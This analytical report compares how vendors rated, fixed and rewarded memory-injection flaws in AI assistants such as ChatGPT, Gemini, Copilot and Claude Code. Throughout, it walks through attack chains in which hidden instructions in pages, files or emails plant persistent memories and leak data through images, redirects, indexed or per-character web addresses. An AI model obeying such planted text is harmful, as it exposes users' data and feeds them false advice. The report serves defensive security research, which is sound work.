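The researchers say 73% of the threats are rated high or worse, but their own list has 10 of 14, or 71%. They also describe all 14 as demonstrated, which is a slight overstatement. They took the memory attack from an earlier blog post about Gemini's web app, and they present phishing and the worm as extensions of attacks they had carried out.

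Memory poisoning was the least serious of the 14 threats that Nassi and colleagues rated. They considered it very likely but listed its impact as negligible in their table, which makes the risk low. In the text, however, they describe the safety impact as minor, which would make the risk medium on their grid.

Medium seems correct under their own rules, since they use disinformation as their example of a minor safety impact. They also rated spam as a medium risk, even though their spam attack lasted for only one session. False information that lasts across sessions probably should not rate lower.

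The 73% figure is therefore poor evidence against Google's rating of the memory report. An outside team using a completely different method rated memory poisoning itself low, or at most medium. The team and Google disagree about likelihood, mostly because they count the user's part in the attack differently.

For nearly all the scenarios, the researchers describe an attack that scores 3 for equipment, opportunity and preparation time, and 2 for expertise, knowledge and user interaction. The average is 2.5, just enough for "very likely". If an assessor accepts Google's point, which Google treated as decisive, and gives user interaction the lowest possible score of 0, the average falls only to 2.17. That is still "likely", and the risk from memory poisoning does not change. Five of the six scores measure what the attacker needs, and none measures how often attacks are attempted.

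Averaging is flawed because one unlikely step makes the whole attack unlikely, however easy the other steps are. Google avoided this mistake by basing its estimate of the attack's likelihood on the user's part. But its reasoning holds only if the user's part is unlikely, and asking for a summary and then replying to it is fairly ordinary.

The two assessments are also based on different attack routes. Google judged a document the user had uploaded, whereas an attacker can send an invitation or email without the user's help. Nassi and colleagues argue that such attacks take almost no extra effort to scale, since the attacker just sends more invitations. Whether a stranger's invitation appears in the calendar depends on the user's settings. Nassi and colleagues gave the memory attack the same interaction score as the invitation attacks, although they list a Google document as its route and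 their scale gives a lower score to queries about recent documents.

The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop defences, and later described a "focused, high-priority effort" that included confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injected prompts. Google had shown much less urgency about Rehberger's earlier report. But the new attacks could open someone's windows or film them at home, so Google's response is weak evidence that it had changed its mind about how serious injected memories are.

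The researchers estimate that their recommended defences would bring every scenario down to medium or below, and memory poisoning to very low. They based this estimate on rescoring what an attacker would need to beat those defences, and they report no test of them.

### Attempts to plant memories at scale

Microsoft (2026) provided some evidence of scale a year after Google's statement, in its study of "Summarize with AI" buttons designed to plant promotional memories. Over 60 days, its researchers collected about 50 of the prompts behind these buttons from links in email traffic. The prompts came from 31 companies, all of them real businesses, in fields including health, finance and legal services, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts contained complete marketing copy for the assistant to store, including product features and selling points.

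The researchers traced the practice to free tools, including the CiteMET software package, whose makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". A site owner can install a plugin without knowing anything about prompt injection, and the resulting button attempts to inject a memory into the AI assistant of every visitor who clicks it.

This is good evidence that attempts at memory injection can scale when there is a financial incentive. It is much weaker evidence of how often they succeed, because the researchers counted prompts and give no figures for how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the entry. In several cases, they could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant.

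The study also covers a different route from the one Google rated. Microsoft lists hidden instructions in documents and emails among the ways to poison a memory, along with prompts that users are tricked into pasting, but the trend it observed relied on links that someone had to click. These links work without a malicious document or a delayed trigger. None of Microsoft's example links is for Gemini.

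The harm is also mostly hypothetical so far. Microsoft gives an invented example of a finance chief who commits millions to a fictional cloud provider because of a planted recommendation. The injection attempts were real, but nobody has shown that they affected anyone's decisions.

Google could still argue that Rehberger's attack would not scale, because each victim has to upload a prepared document and then reply, but it would be hard to argue this about memory injection in general. Microsoft compares the buttons to adware and search result manipulation, and if anything they fit Google's abuse label better than Rehberger's attack did. They misuse a feature that lets websites prefill a prompt, and they matter mainly because there could be so many of them.

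### Microsoft's severity classification

Microsoft's security response centre rates AI flaws using published guidelines, which the company introduced in August 2023 with *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. In the version online in June 2026, the severity of a prompt injection depends on what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to do anything.

| What the attacker can do | No user interaction | One or more clicks |
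|---|---|---|
| Steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | Critical | Important |
| Influence the model's output | No severity rating | No severity rating |

Microsoft handles problems with the content of a model's output separately. It decides whether they are in scope for investigation but gives them no severity rating and typically pays no bounty for them.

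Under Microsoft's severity ratings, a memory write that leads to data theft is Critical if the attack requires no action from the victim and Important if the victim has to click. The rating for a memory write on its own depends on what counts as a "privileged action", a term Microsoft doesn't define. Saving an entry in someone else's memory could count, because it is an action on that person's behalf and uses a tool that outsiders have no right to use. An attack like Rehberger's would then be Important.

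Triage staff could also reason that the false entry only influences what the assistant says later, in which case it gets no rating. It would fit the content categories poorly too. The closest is "information integrity", which covers false or misleading content intended to deceive people or manipulate public understanding, and a lie about one user's age has little to do with public understanding.

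Microsoft could therefore give the same report its second-highest severity grade or no grade at all, depending on how someone interprets two words. It seems better to count the memory write as an action, since the attacker has changed stored data before the model produces any later answer.

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes five reports that Rehberger sent Microsoft over a few weeks, beginning in October 2025. He used documents to add and delete memories in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's workplace assistant. He also got Copilot to display a web page preview and fetch a font from his server, with the user's data written into the address. By combining these techniques, he planted a memory that made Copilot leak passwords in later conversations.

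In December 2025, Microsoft reported that it had fixed the memory writes. It awarded a bounty that month for the main data theft exploit, which it finished fixing in March 2026. Microsoft evidently thought the memory writes were worth fixing, but Rehberger gives no separate severity rating for them, so it is unclear how Microsoft interprets "privileged actions".

A case from August 2026 has the same limitation. *CoSnitch* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes three flaws in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. One let a web page write instructions into the user's Copilot memory as soon as the user asked for a summary. The attack did not require a second message from the user, which was one of the two user actions behind Google's low likelihood rating.

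The other two flaws let a link run a prompt automatically and let that prompt send data from the user's connected accounts to an attacker. Microsoft scored the chain 8.8 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Varonis considers each flaw serious by itself, but we can't tell from a combined score how much the memory write contributed. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

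### A worked CVSS example

Scores out of 10 like that one usually come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, a public formula that many vendors and databases use. Version 3.1 has eight base metrics. Attack vector, attack complexity, privileges required and user interaction describe how an attacker reaches the flaw. Scope covers whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. The other three rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each as none, low or high.

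The scores below are illustrative, not vendor ratings. They are for a network attack that requires user interaction but no privileges, with unchanged scope and no loss of availability. Attack complexity is low unless the table indicates otherwise.

With those choices, the part of the score for ease of attack is:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84

The part for impact is:

6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

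C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each scored 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The base score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place. A low loss of integrity alone adds 6.42 × 0.22, or about 1.41, for a total of 4.25, which rounds up to a score of 4.3.

| Illustrative case | Confidentiality loss | Integrity loss | Score | Grade |
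|---|---|---|---|---|
| False memory with limited consequences | None | Low | 4.3 | Medium |
| False memory with serious consequences | None | High | 6.5 | Medium |
| Data theft plus a limited change to memory | High | Low | 7.1 | High |
| False memory with limited consequences and high attack complexity | None | Low | 3.1 | Low |

The choice between low and high integrity loss depends mainly on how much the attacker can change and how serious the direct consequences are. A false memory that the user likes ice cream is clearly low. A standing instruction that affects medical advice is arguably high, and so is one of Varonis's examples, in which researchers planted a memory in Copilot that a known security flaw posed no risk. Either choice gives a severity rating of Medium, the same rating Tenable gave its own ChatGPT finding.

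In this example, the score drops to Low, the rating Google gave, only if attack complexity is high. Google's stated reasons would not justify a high value, because CVSS already counts the need to trick the user under user interaction. High complexity is for attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control. An assessor might choose it if the injection worked only occasionally, but Google did not make that argument.

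Microsoft rated the attack complexity of Rehberger's Copilot data theft as high. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) lists the score as 5.3, with a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) shows that Microsoft filed the flaw under command injection, the category where MITRE also places prompt injection.

The score includes no integrity loss, although Rehberger described the persistent version of the attack as compromising both the confidentiality and the integrity of every later conversation. Microsoft may have meant the score to cover only the leak, since it had already fixed the memory writes when it published the identifier in March 2026.

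Other Copilot flaws show that integrity can count for more. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) lists a flaw that let hidden instructions in files or emails manipulate Copilot's summaries, with the same combination that gives 7.1 in the illustration. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-42893* (2026) records a score of 7.5 for a tampering flaw with a high loss of integrity and no other loss. It scores higher than 6.5 because the attack needed no user interaction. Neither entry mentions assistant memory, but both show that a flaw can get a high score without any data leaving the account.

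A CVSS score and a vendor's own grade can also differ considerably. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) gives a score of 6.5 to a Copilot flaw with a high loss of confidentiality, the same score a high loss of integrity would produce. The Next Web reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical on its own scale, although Microsoft's published classification points to Important because the attack took one click. Microsoft treats the classification as guidance and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, which may explain the higher grade.

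### Persistence

None of the eight CVSS metrics measures how long the damage lasts. A false statement that affects one answer and a false memory that affects answers for two years can get the same score. CVSS 4.0 has an optional metric for how a system recovers after an attack, but it does not change the score.

Microsoft's severity table has no entry for duration either, although the company clearly thinks it matters. In a June 2026 post drawing on cases reported by Rehberger and two other researchers, Microsoft (2026) warned that memory turns passing threats into persistent ones. By the time a planted entry takes effect, the user is less alert and investigators have more trouble finding the source.

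Nassi and colleagues come closest to scoring this, because their operational scale depends on how hard the damage is to undo. A false memory would rate as minor because deleting it takes a moment, but the user has to know that it exists. Varonis points out that an injected Copilot memory survives a password change and a new login, both standard steps after an attack, and stays until the user finds and deletes it.

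An assessor who wants CVSS to reflect this has to use judgement, for instance by rating the loss of integrity as high because the false entry will keep affecting answers. In the worked example, that raises the score from 4.3 to 6.5, which is still Medium.

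## What the fixes changed: exfiltration channels and memory writes

A planted memory stays in place until the user finds and deletes it, so it matters what a vendor means when it calls such a report fixed. Microsoft reported a fix for Copilot's memory writes in December 2025 and finished closing the main data leak three months later. OpenAI, by contrast, closed a data leak in ChatGPT in September 2024 but left documents able to plant false memories.

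### Three places to stop an attack

A vendor can intervene in a memory attack when the assistant saves the injected entry, recalls it, or sends data out.

A **channel fix** closes a route that data could leave through. If ChatGPT blocks images from an attacker's server, a planted instruction to send conversations there fails. But the instruction stays in memory, along with any false facts the attacker added.

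A **write fix** stops an outsider's text from changing the memory, or makes the user approve the change. It can keep both false facts and standing instructions from being saved, but it doesn't affect entries an attacker has already planted. An attacker can also still use an injected instruction to steal data within a single chat.

A **recall fix** limits what a stored entry can do in later conversations. For example, the vendor could stop the assistant from opening web addresses it finds in memory, or give entries less authority than the system prompt. This helps even if a bad entry is already stored, but a false fact can still mislead the assistant if the assistant uses it.

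### ChatGPT's image channel, 2023 to 2024

Rehberger told OpenAI in April 2023 that images could carry data out of ChatGPT. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw at the time, and Microsoft fixed it in May with a Content-Security-Policy header, which lists where a page may load images and other resources from. Rehberger recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that OpenAI showed little interest in fixing the problem.

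OpenAI introduced a check called url_safe that December. When an answer contained an image, the ChatGPT web page sent the image's address to OpenAI's server and displayed the image only if the server approved. Rehberger called this "not perfect, but a step into the right direction" in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. Willison (2023) found the design a bit weird in a post with the same title, because OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside domains.

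The check also ran only if the app requested it. The web version did, but the iPhone app did not, and Rehberger warned about this at the time. The macOS and Android apps that OpenAI released in 2024 did not request it either.

ChatGPT's memory made the gap more serious. The attack that Rehberger demonstrated to OpenAI in June 2024 had four steps:

1. A user of the macOS app asks ChatGPT to read a website that contains hidden instructions.
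2. ChatGPT saves a memory instructing it to add an image from the attacker's server to its replies and to put the conversation in the image's address.
3. The app loads the image without checking the address, and the server records what the user and ChatGPT wrote.
4. In each new chat, ChatGPT reads the memory and sends that conversation out too.

The attacker could make the image invisible. Rehberger added that the connection could technically also deliver new instructions to ChatGPT, which would give the attacker continuing control.

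In July the text Rehberger had placed on the website stopped working, but he soon found a version that worked. He doesn't say what had changed. OpenAI may have trained the model to resist the original text or started to filter it.

OpenAI fixed the leak in version 1.2024.247 of the app in September, 17 months after the original report about images. Rehberger wrote on Embrace The Red that messages could no longer leak through images, but that a website or document "can still invoke the memory tool to store arbitrary memories". He advised users to check their memories regularly. The fix matched OpenAI's triage decisions, since OpenAI had closed the May report about false memories as a safety issue.

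### Leaks through approved addresses

ChatGPT could leak data by opening web pages as well as by loading images. By 2024, OpenAI had a separate rule that ChatGPT would open a web address only if it appeared in full in the prompt, so an attacker could not make ChatGPT add private data to the end of the address.

In *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, Schwartzman (2024) got around the rule by supplying a complete address for each age range. The hidden instruction told ChatGPT to open the one that matched the user. The attacker could then infer the user's approximate age from the page ChatGPT requested from the attacker's server.

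Choosing which of *n* addresses to request reveals at most log₂ *n* bits of information. Schwartzman's demonstration used six age ranges, so each request leaked about 2.6 bits. That is very little, but an attacker can supply more addresses or narrow down the answer over several attacks. Each extra question with two equally likely answers halves the remaining possibilities.

The victim in the demonstration pasted a long piece of code from scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, into ChatGPT without noticing the instruction inside it. Schwartzman suggested that an attacker could persuade people to do this by promising a funny response. ChatGPT needed only the user's age range, which it could infer from a remark about finishing high school or retiring soon.

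If ChatGPT had no such information yet, the attacker could use memory to collect it. Schwartzman proposed two injections, perhaps a month apart. The first would have ChatGPT save anything the user revealed about their age, and the second would extract it. The first injection contains no web address, so a check on links would not catch it.

Schwartzman reported the problem through Bugcrowd, where it was marked "non applicable". MITRE told him it could not issue a CVE identifier because customers do not control ChatGPT. This refusal was consistent with the CVE rules at the time. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency also declined to act, citing OpenAI's terms of use. Schwartzman understood the reply to mean that the terms make users solely responsible for what they put into ChatGPT and what comes out.

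Schwartzman then published, arguing that OpenAI could stop the leak by temporarily preventing ChatGPT from opening addresses that users supplied. That would have been a simple fix for the exfiltration channel, but it would also have removed a feature he called extremely useful.

In October 2024, Rehberger reported several ways to bypass url_safe. One used windows.net, a Microsoft domain that url_safe accepted. Anyone can rent storage on that domain and read the log of requests to that storage, so an image address there could deliver data to an attacker. Rehberger found a similar weakness in apache.org.

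OpenAI still had not fixed some of these bypasses in 2025, when Rehberger published one in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. By then ChatGPT was adding material from recent conversations to the system prompt, so a malicious PDF could make it send out past chats as well as the current one. Rehberger demonstrated this and wrote that an attacker could take memories the same way.

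Rehberger had asked OpenAI about a fix several times over the previous month without getting an update. He withheld the text of the attack. He also recommended that OpenAI publish its list of safe domains and let business customers manage their own.

Tenable found that url_safe always accepted bing.com as well. Links in Bing's search results begin at a bing.com address and redirect to the listed site, so any site that Bing listed had an address that passed the check. An attacker could not add data to these links, so Tenable got Bing to list a page for each letter of the alphabet and then had ChatGPT spell out the stolen text one image at a time.

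Tenable reported the bypass on 10 December 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it the same day. Tenable had asked for an update six times by 4 March, according to the log in its *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025). OpenAI added someone to the conversation in January but, according to the log, never said whether it would fix the problem.

### Tenable's seven findings on ChatGPT

The "Command Memories" report that Tenable sent OpenAI later that month is about the memory write itself. SearchGPT, the model that reads web pages for ChatGPT, had no access to memories. But a comment on a page could get SearchGPT to include instructions in its answer, and ChatGPT then read the answer and followed them.

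Tenable's advisory describes the flaw as unpatched, and its log shows no reply to Tenable's six status requests. The log ends in March 2025, so the advisory is weak evidence about how ChatGPT behaves now.

In November 2025 Tenable listed the memory technique among seven findings. The company said it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of them and that several still worked in ChatGPT 5. It did not identify which, as TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* noted, but its demonstrations and individual advisories give a partial answer.

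| Finding | Fix recorded by Tenable | Used in a ChatGPT 5 demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a comment on a page that the user asks about | None | Yes |
| Instructions on a page that ChatGPT finds by searching | None | Yes |
| A link that submits a prompt when the user clicks it | July 2025 | No |
| Bing links that pass url_safe | None | Yes |
| Instructions to ChatGPT inside SearchGPT's answer | None | Yes |
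| Hiding those instructions from the user | None | Yes |
| Getting ChatGPT to save a memory through SearchGPT's answer | None | No; shown on ChatGPT 4o |

Tenable did most of its research on ChatGPT 4o and may not have repeated the memory-write test on ChatGPT 5, so the last row doesn't mean that OpenAI had fixed the memory write. In the 4o demonstration, ChatGPT saved an instruction to leak private information in every response, and the Bing links carried the data out.

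It is also unclear how long the Bing route stayed open. Rehberger writes that OpenAI stopped the bypasses he had presented by strengthening url_safe around August 2025. Tenable used its own bypass against ChatGPT 5 but doesn't date the test, so both accounts could be correct.

For its finding on search results, Tenable built a website that showed ordinary visitors a normal page but served injected instructions to OpenAI's search crawler. According to Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025), OpenAI replied three times between January and March 2025. It said it was looking into the report or would ask the relevant teams. Tenable published the finding without a fix.

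The link that submitted a prompt got much more attention. After its first fix failed, OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas on 8 May 2025. Tenable suggested some and later warned that it would publish on 14 July. On 11 July OpenAI replied that it had improved url_safe and added protection against automatic submission.

The new protection relies on a header the browser sends to indicate whether a request came from another website. It comes close to blocking injected memory writes through this one route. An example in Tenable's advisory used the link to make ChatGPT save a rule in memory. Under the new design, the prompt presumably waits until the user sends it. A user who sends it without reading it still gets the false memory, and the change doesn't address instructions inside documents.

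### Gemini's saved information

Google had been blocking similar exfiltration channels in Gemini. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Gemini does not display images from external addresses and checks links for signs of danger. Tenable's researchers noticed these defences while preparing their attacks, and found that Gemini also redirected links through a google.com address. They therefore looked for a tool that would send the data instead, as Tenable's *The Trifecta* explains.

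An injected prompt could make Gemini's browsing tool open a page on the attacker's server, with the user's saved information and location in the URL. Gemini did not ask the user to confirm the request.

Tenable reported this on 16 April 2025, and Google classified it as an abuse risk the next day. Google rated its severity S2 on 5 June and said on 18 June that it had fixed it. According to Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, Google now prevents data from leaving through the browser during an indirect prompt injection. Tenable confirmed that its attack no longer worked.

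Google had also called Rehberger's false memories an abuse risk, but it rated them low for both likelihood and impact. Researchers therefore can't infer much from the label alone about whether Google will fix a problem. Tenable's attack took data out of the account, which is the most obvious difference between the two reports, but two reports are too few to establish that this is why Google treated them differently. Google's fix for the browsing tool did not change who could modify the saved information.

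Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* (2025) describes another Gemini flaw that let a malicious web page secretly add searches to a user's search history. Gemini read that history to personalise its answers, so the added searches acted as injected prompts and could expose the user's location and saved memory. A confirmation box on Gemini's memory tool would not have prevented this, because the attack wrote to the search history instead of to memory.

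### OpenAI's link rule of 2026

Under a stricter approach that OpenAI described in January 2026, ChatGPT may load a web address automatically only if OpenAI's crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it has found is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. If the crawler hasn't found the address, ChatGPT looks for a different site or warns the user before opening the original address.

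OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites isn't enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and Tenable had exploited Bing's redirects. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that users might click through them without thinking.

The new rule deals well with the June 2024 attack, because the crawler cannot have seen an image address containing somebody's conversation before. The same applies to windows.net addresses with private data added.

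The rule is less effective when stolen data is encoded in the choice among fixed addresses, because the attacker can publish all of them in advance. Rehberger described this trick in 2023, and Embrace The Red notes that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges it. A website with 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, could receive stolen text one character at a time, with each request carrying up to about 5.2 bits. With 4,096 pages, each standing for a common word, each request could carry up to 12 bits.

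Rehberger suggests preventing the assistant from opening the same address twice in one session, or storing the response for a few minutes so that the assistant doesn't need to open the address again. Either measure would make it hard to spell a word with a repeated letter. He still considers OpenAI's rule a significant improvement, but he worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about it and could release a feature without it, as happened with url_safe and the macOS app.

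OpenAI's rule is meant to stop ChatGPT from quietly leaking a user's data through a web address. OpenAI says the rule doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. OpenAI's post doesn't mention memory.

### Fixes aimed at memory itself

OpenAI had put some restrictions on memory by the time Radware reported ZombieAgent in September 2025. Radware describes two of them:

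- If ChatGPT used a connector, which links it to a service such as Gmail or Google Drive, it could not use memory in the same chat.
- ChatGPT could not open an attacker's web address that came from memory.

The first restriction made it harder for a malicious email to plant a memory. The second limited what ChatGPT could do with an instruction already in memory, so it is a recall fix.

Radware's researchers got past both. They found that ChatGPT could still use a connector after reading its memory, and that a file the user shared could still change memories. They therefore created a file that planted two rules in ChatGPT's memory. Whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT was to find an email with a particular subject and follow the instructions in it. It was also to save any sensitive information that the user shared.

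The planted memory didn't need to contain a web address because the email listed a separate one for each character. ChatGPT opened these addresses in sequence to spell out the data. Radware supplied a different set for each position to keep the characters in order. With 26 letters and 10 digits, a ten-character string would take 360 addresses.

Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September, four days after the first report, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware doesn't explain the fix. According to CCStartup's *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026), a repost of an Ars Technica article, ChatGPT stopped opening links from emails unless they were in a well-known public index or the user had provided them in the chat. This restriction closely matches the link rule OpenAI described later in January.

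This fix also addresses an exfiltration channel. Neither Radware nor OpenAI says whether a shared file can still write to ChatGPT's memory, or whether ChatGPT can still read an instruction from memory and then open the user's email. That matters because Radware also got ChatGPT to give harmful advice by altering a stored medical history, an attack that doesn't require sending data anywhere.

After a report from the technology company Cisco, Anthropic changed how its programming assistant, Claude Code, handles stored memories. Claude Code keeps these memories as notes in files on the user's computer. Cisco found that the version it tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, so Claude treated them as highly authoritative.

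The attack began when a user asked Claude to set up a software project from an untrusted source. Claude offered to install the packages it needed, and the user agreed. During the installation, a script in the project overwrote the memory files for every project on the computer. Unlike in the ChatGPT cases, ordinary code changed the memory, without the model having to save anything.

Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every response with a certain phrase, and Claude followed it each time. They then planted bad security advice. When they asked where to keep an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service, Claude recommended putting it in a source file that would be shared with the rest of the project, and gave no warning.

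In version 2.1.50 Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt. This is the clearest recall fix among these cases, and Cisco says the change significantly reduces the problem Cisco found. Cisco doesn't report testing how Claude treats the same false memories after the change, so it is hard to say how much less influence they have.

The change also does not address other parts of the attack. Cisco's script had altered a settings file that could add text to Claude's input before every prompt, and had changed the user's command line so that automatic memory would turn back on. Anthropic trusts scripts running under the user's account and intentionally lets them modify settings and memories. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, one of the Cisco researchers called the new version the right fix for the path they had found, but warned that the wider problem of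 trusted memory remained.

Windsurf, another AI programming assistant, had no approval step when Rehberger examined it in 2025. A malicious comment in a source file could make it save a memory, and the attacker could then use an image to extract the user's conversations. Rehberger reported this on 30 May. The company acknowledged the report a few days later but did not answer his further questions, so he published after three months. Windsurf then promised fixes without giving a date.

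Rehberger wanted Windsurf to suggest memories to the user instead of adding them automatically. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf* reports that two other programming assistants, Devin and Manus, already suggested memories this way. A confirmation step is therefore practical, at least for programmers. Casual users who chat with an assistant all day may have less patience for it.

Microsoft's repair of Copilot included a write fix, but probably not of that sort. Rehberger thinks Microsoft trained the model to resist the instructions and blocked some malicious content before it reached the model. When he retried an attack on the consumer version shortly before his 2026 talk, Copilot consistently blocked his document, though it may miss other malicious documents.

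Fixing memory writes also doesn't show whether an attacker has already used the flaw. According to Embrace The Red, as of April 2026 Microsoft documented that memory actions in its workplace Copilot were not recorded in the audit log. Companies could not use that log to find employees whose memories had changed before December.

### Whether vendors should close the channel first

Rehberger makes a good case for fixing the exfiltration channel first. An assistant can leak private data through prompt injection if it can access that data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A workplace assistant that cannot read email or shared documents isn't much use, so Rehberger argues that vendors can realistically control only the outside communication.

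Ordinary code can control an exfiltration channel quite reliably. OpenAI's link rule checks whether an address is in an index, and a clever prompt doesn't change the result. A defence that depends on the model recognising a malicious instruction is much less predictable.

Stolen data is usually the more urgent harm, because a user can delete a false memory but can't get a stolen email back. Rehberger seems to share this priority. He offered to publish the full details of his Windsurf attack once the company had fixed the leak, without also requiring a fix for the memory tool.

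The argument is weaker if it assumes that only a few exfiltration channels exist. Researchers used images, web pages, redirects, fonts and a browsing tool, and when vendors closed one channel, somebody often found another. OpenAI's 2026 rule is better because it covers many of these channels at once, but OpenAI can still fail to apply it to a new feature.

By contrast, ChatGPT saved memories through a single tool in 2024. OpenAI's software carried out the model's request to save a memory, so it could have asked the user first, and ordinary code could also have enforced that step. The main objection is inconvenience, especially if users receive so many confirmation prompts that they stop reading them.

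Such a step may be harder to add now because ChatGPT's newer memory builds a summary from past chats in the background, so there is no obvious moment to ask about each entry. Before making the summary, OpenAI would probably need to track which information came from outsiders. It has not said whether it does this.

Closing the exfiltration channel also doesn't prevent false advice. Radware's altered medical history and Cisco's bad programming advice both worked without such a channel. Neither team found evidence of an attacker doing this to real users, but the demonstrations show that data theft isn't the only serious consequence.

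Whether a stored instruction can leak data through the next open channel depends on the instruction. The memory in Rehberger's 2024 demonstration relied on a particular image address, so it would have stopped leaking data once OpenAI blocked that route. None of these researchers reports an old planted memory that became dangerous again after someone found a new bypass.

ZombieAgent's memory was more flexible because it contained an instruction for ChatGPT to look for further instructions in an email. The attacker could presumably send another email with a different way to get the data out, so the old memory would still be useful after OpenAI fixed the original channel, unless OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from acting on that memory.

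An attacker can also plant a new memory after each fix. OpenAI's September 2024 fix to the macOS app stopped one leak but left the conditions for another persistent attack in place. By the end of December, Tenable had reported another way to write memories and another way past url_safe.

It was therefore reasonable for OpenAI to close the leak first, but its long delay in doing so is hard to defend. Leaving the memory write open afterwards was a mistake. A confirmation step in September 2024 would have let users reject the entries that Tenable and Radware later used to make their attacks last, though it would not have stopped data theft within a single chat.

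## Which memory-injection reports a bug bounty accepts

A bug bounty covers only the kinds of report that its published rules allow. A vendor can therefore agree that a memory flaw is real and severe, fix it and still pay the reporter nothing.

A report could be correct and serious and still earn no bounty. Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, researchers whose reports don't qualify for an award may still get public credit if Microsoft fixes the flaw as a result. Microsoft also typically pays nothing for a category of flaw if it is already investigating a broad mitigation for that category. Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 has a similar rule. Anthropic is reworking the step at which Claude Code asks permission to run a command, and it warns that it will probably close reports of ways to bypass that step as duplicates if the rework will fix those bypasses.

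A vendor can also pay for a report without changing the product. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report if its only response is to describe the risk in its documentation.

A vendor may pay for a report and leave no public record of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes rewards that the three companies paid for flaws in AI agents (assistants that carry out tasks for a user) but did not publicise. The absence of a public advisory is therefore weak evidence that a vendor rejected a report.

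### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

When OpenAI closed Rehberger's May 2024 report as a "Model Safety Issue", it had a feedback form for such problems but no public bounty. On 25 March 2026 it opened the Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of abuse and safety risks "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability" (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers can now be paid for such reports without showing that the problem is a security vulnerability.

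The category closest to memory injection is third-party prompt injection. OpenAI covers cases where an attacker's text can "reliably hijack a victim's agent" and trick it into leaking the user's sensitive information or performing a harmful action. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time.

It isn't obvious that ordinary ChatGPT counts as an agent here, since OpenAI's examples are its browser and ChatGPT Agent. However, SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the rules also cover Connectors and other ChatGPT tools that act for the user or access data as the user. The memory tool probably qualifies because it changes the user's stored data.

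It is harder to say whether saving a false memory is a "harmful action". Deleting everything in a user's memory surely is, and planting a false medical history could be, but planting a false taste for ice cream probably isn't. OpenAI doesn't explain whether it would judge the entry in the report or the worst entry an attacker could plant by the same method, and that choice could decide whether it accepts a memory report.

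Another clause might help a researcher whose report doesn't fit. OpenAI accepts reports of other potentially harmful actions by its agents if they indicate "plausible and material harm". This clause has no 50% threshold, but it covers only actions that aren't on the list, and OpenAI could reasonably answer that third-party prompt injection is already listed.

OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The old bounty had a similar requirement, that reports describe discrete bugs OpenAI can fix directly. Adding a confirmation step before memory changes would meet the remediation requirement about as well as any fix for a prompt injection flaw could.

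OpenAI's safety and security teams both triage the reports and can move them between the two programmes. This is better for researchers than the old arrangement, in which the safety label made a report ineligible for a bounty. But the safety programme has a much lower maximum reward. According to SecurityWeek, it pays up to $7,500, and only for high-severity, consistently reproducible issues with clear recommendations for fixing them. The security programme's maximum was $20,000 when it opened, according to Fortune (2023), and ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports a later five-fold increase, which brings it to $100,000.

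Few researchers should expect to be paid close to either maximum. In the security programme's first days, Fortune counted 14 accepted vulnerabilities, which paid an average of $1,287.50. Most rewards were between $200 and $300, and the largest was $6,500. OpenAI also keeps discretion over whether to pay for a safety report and how much.

### Google's rewards for AI flaws

A report that Google labeled an abuse risk could still earn a reward, because Google ran a bounty for abuse risks too. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google contrasts this with a security vulnerability, "where an identified loophole requires a fix". Abuse risks are often inherent to a feature, so Google usually keeps the feature and adds protections against exploitation at scale.

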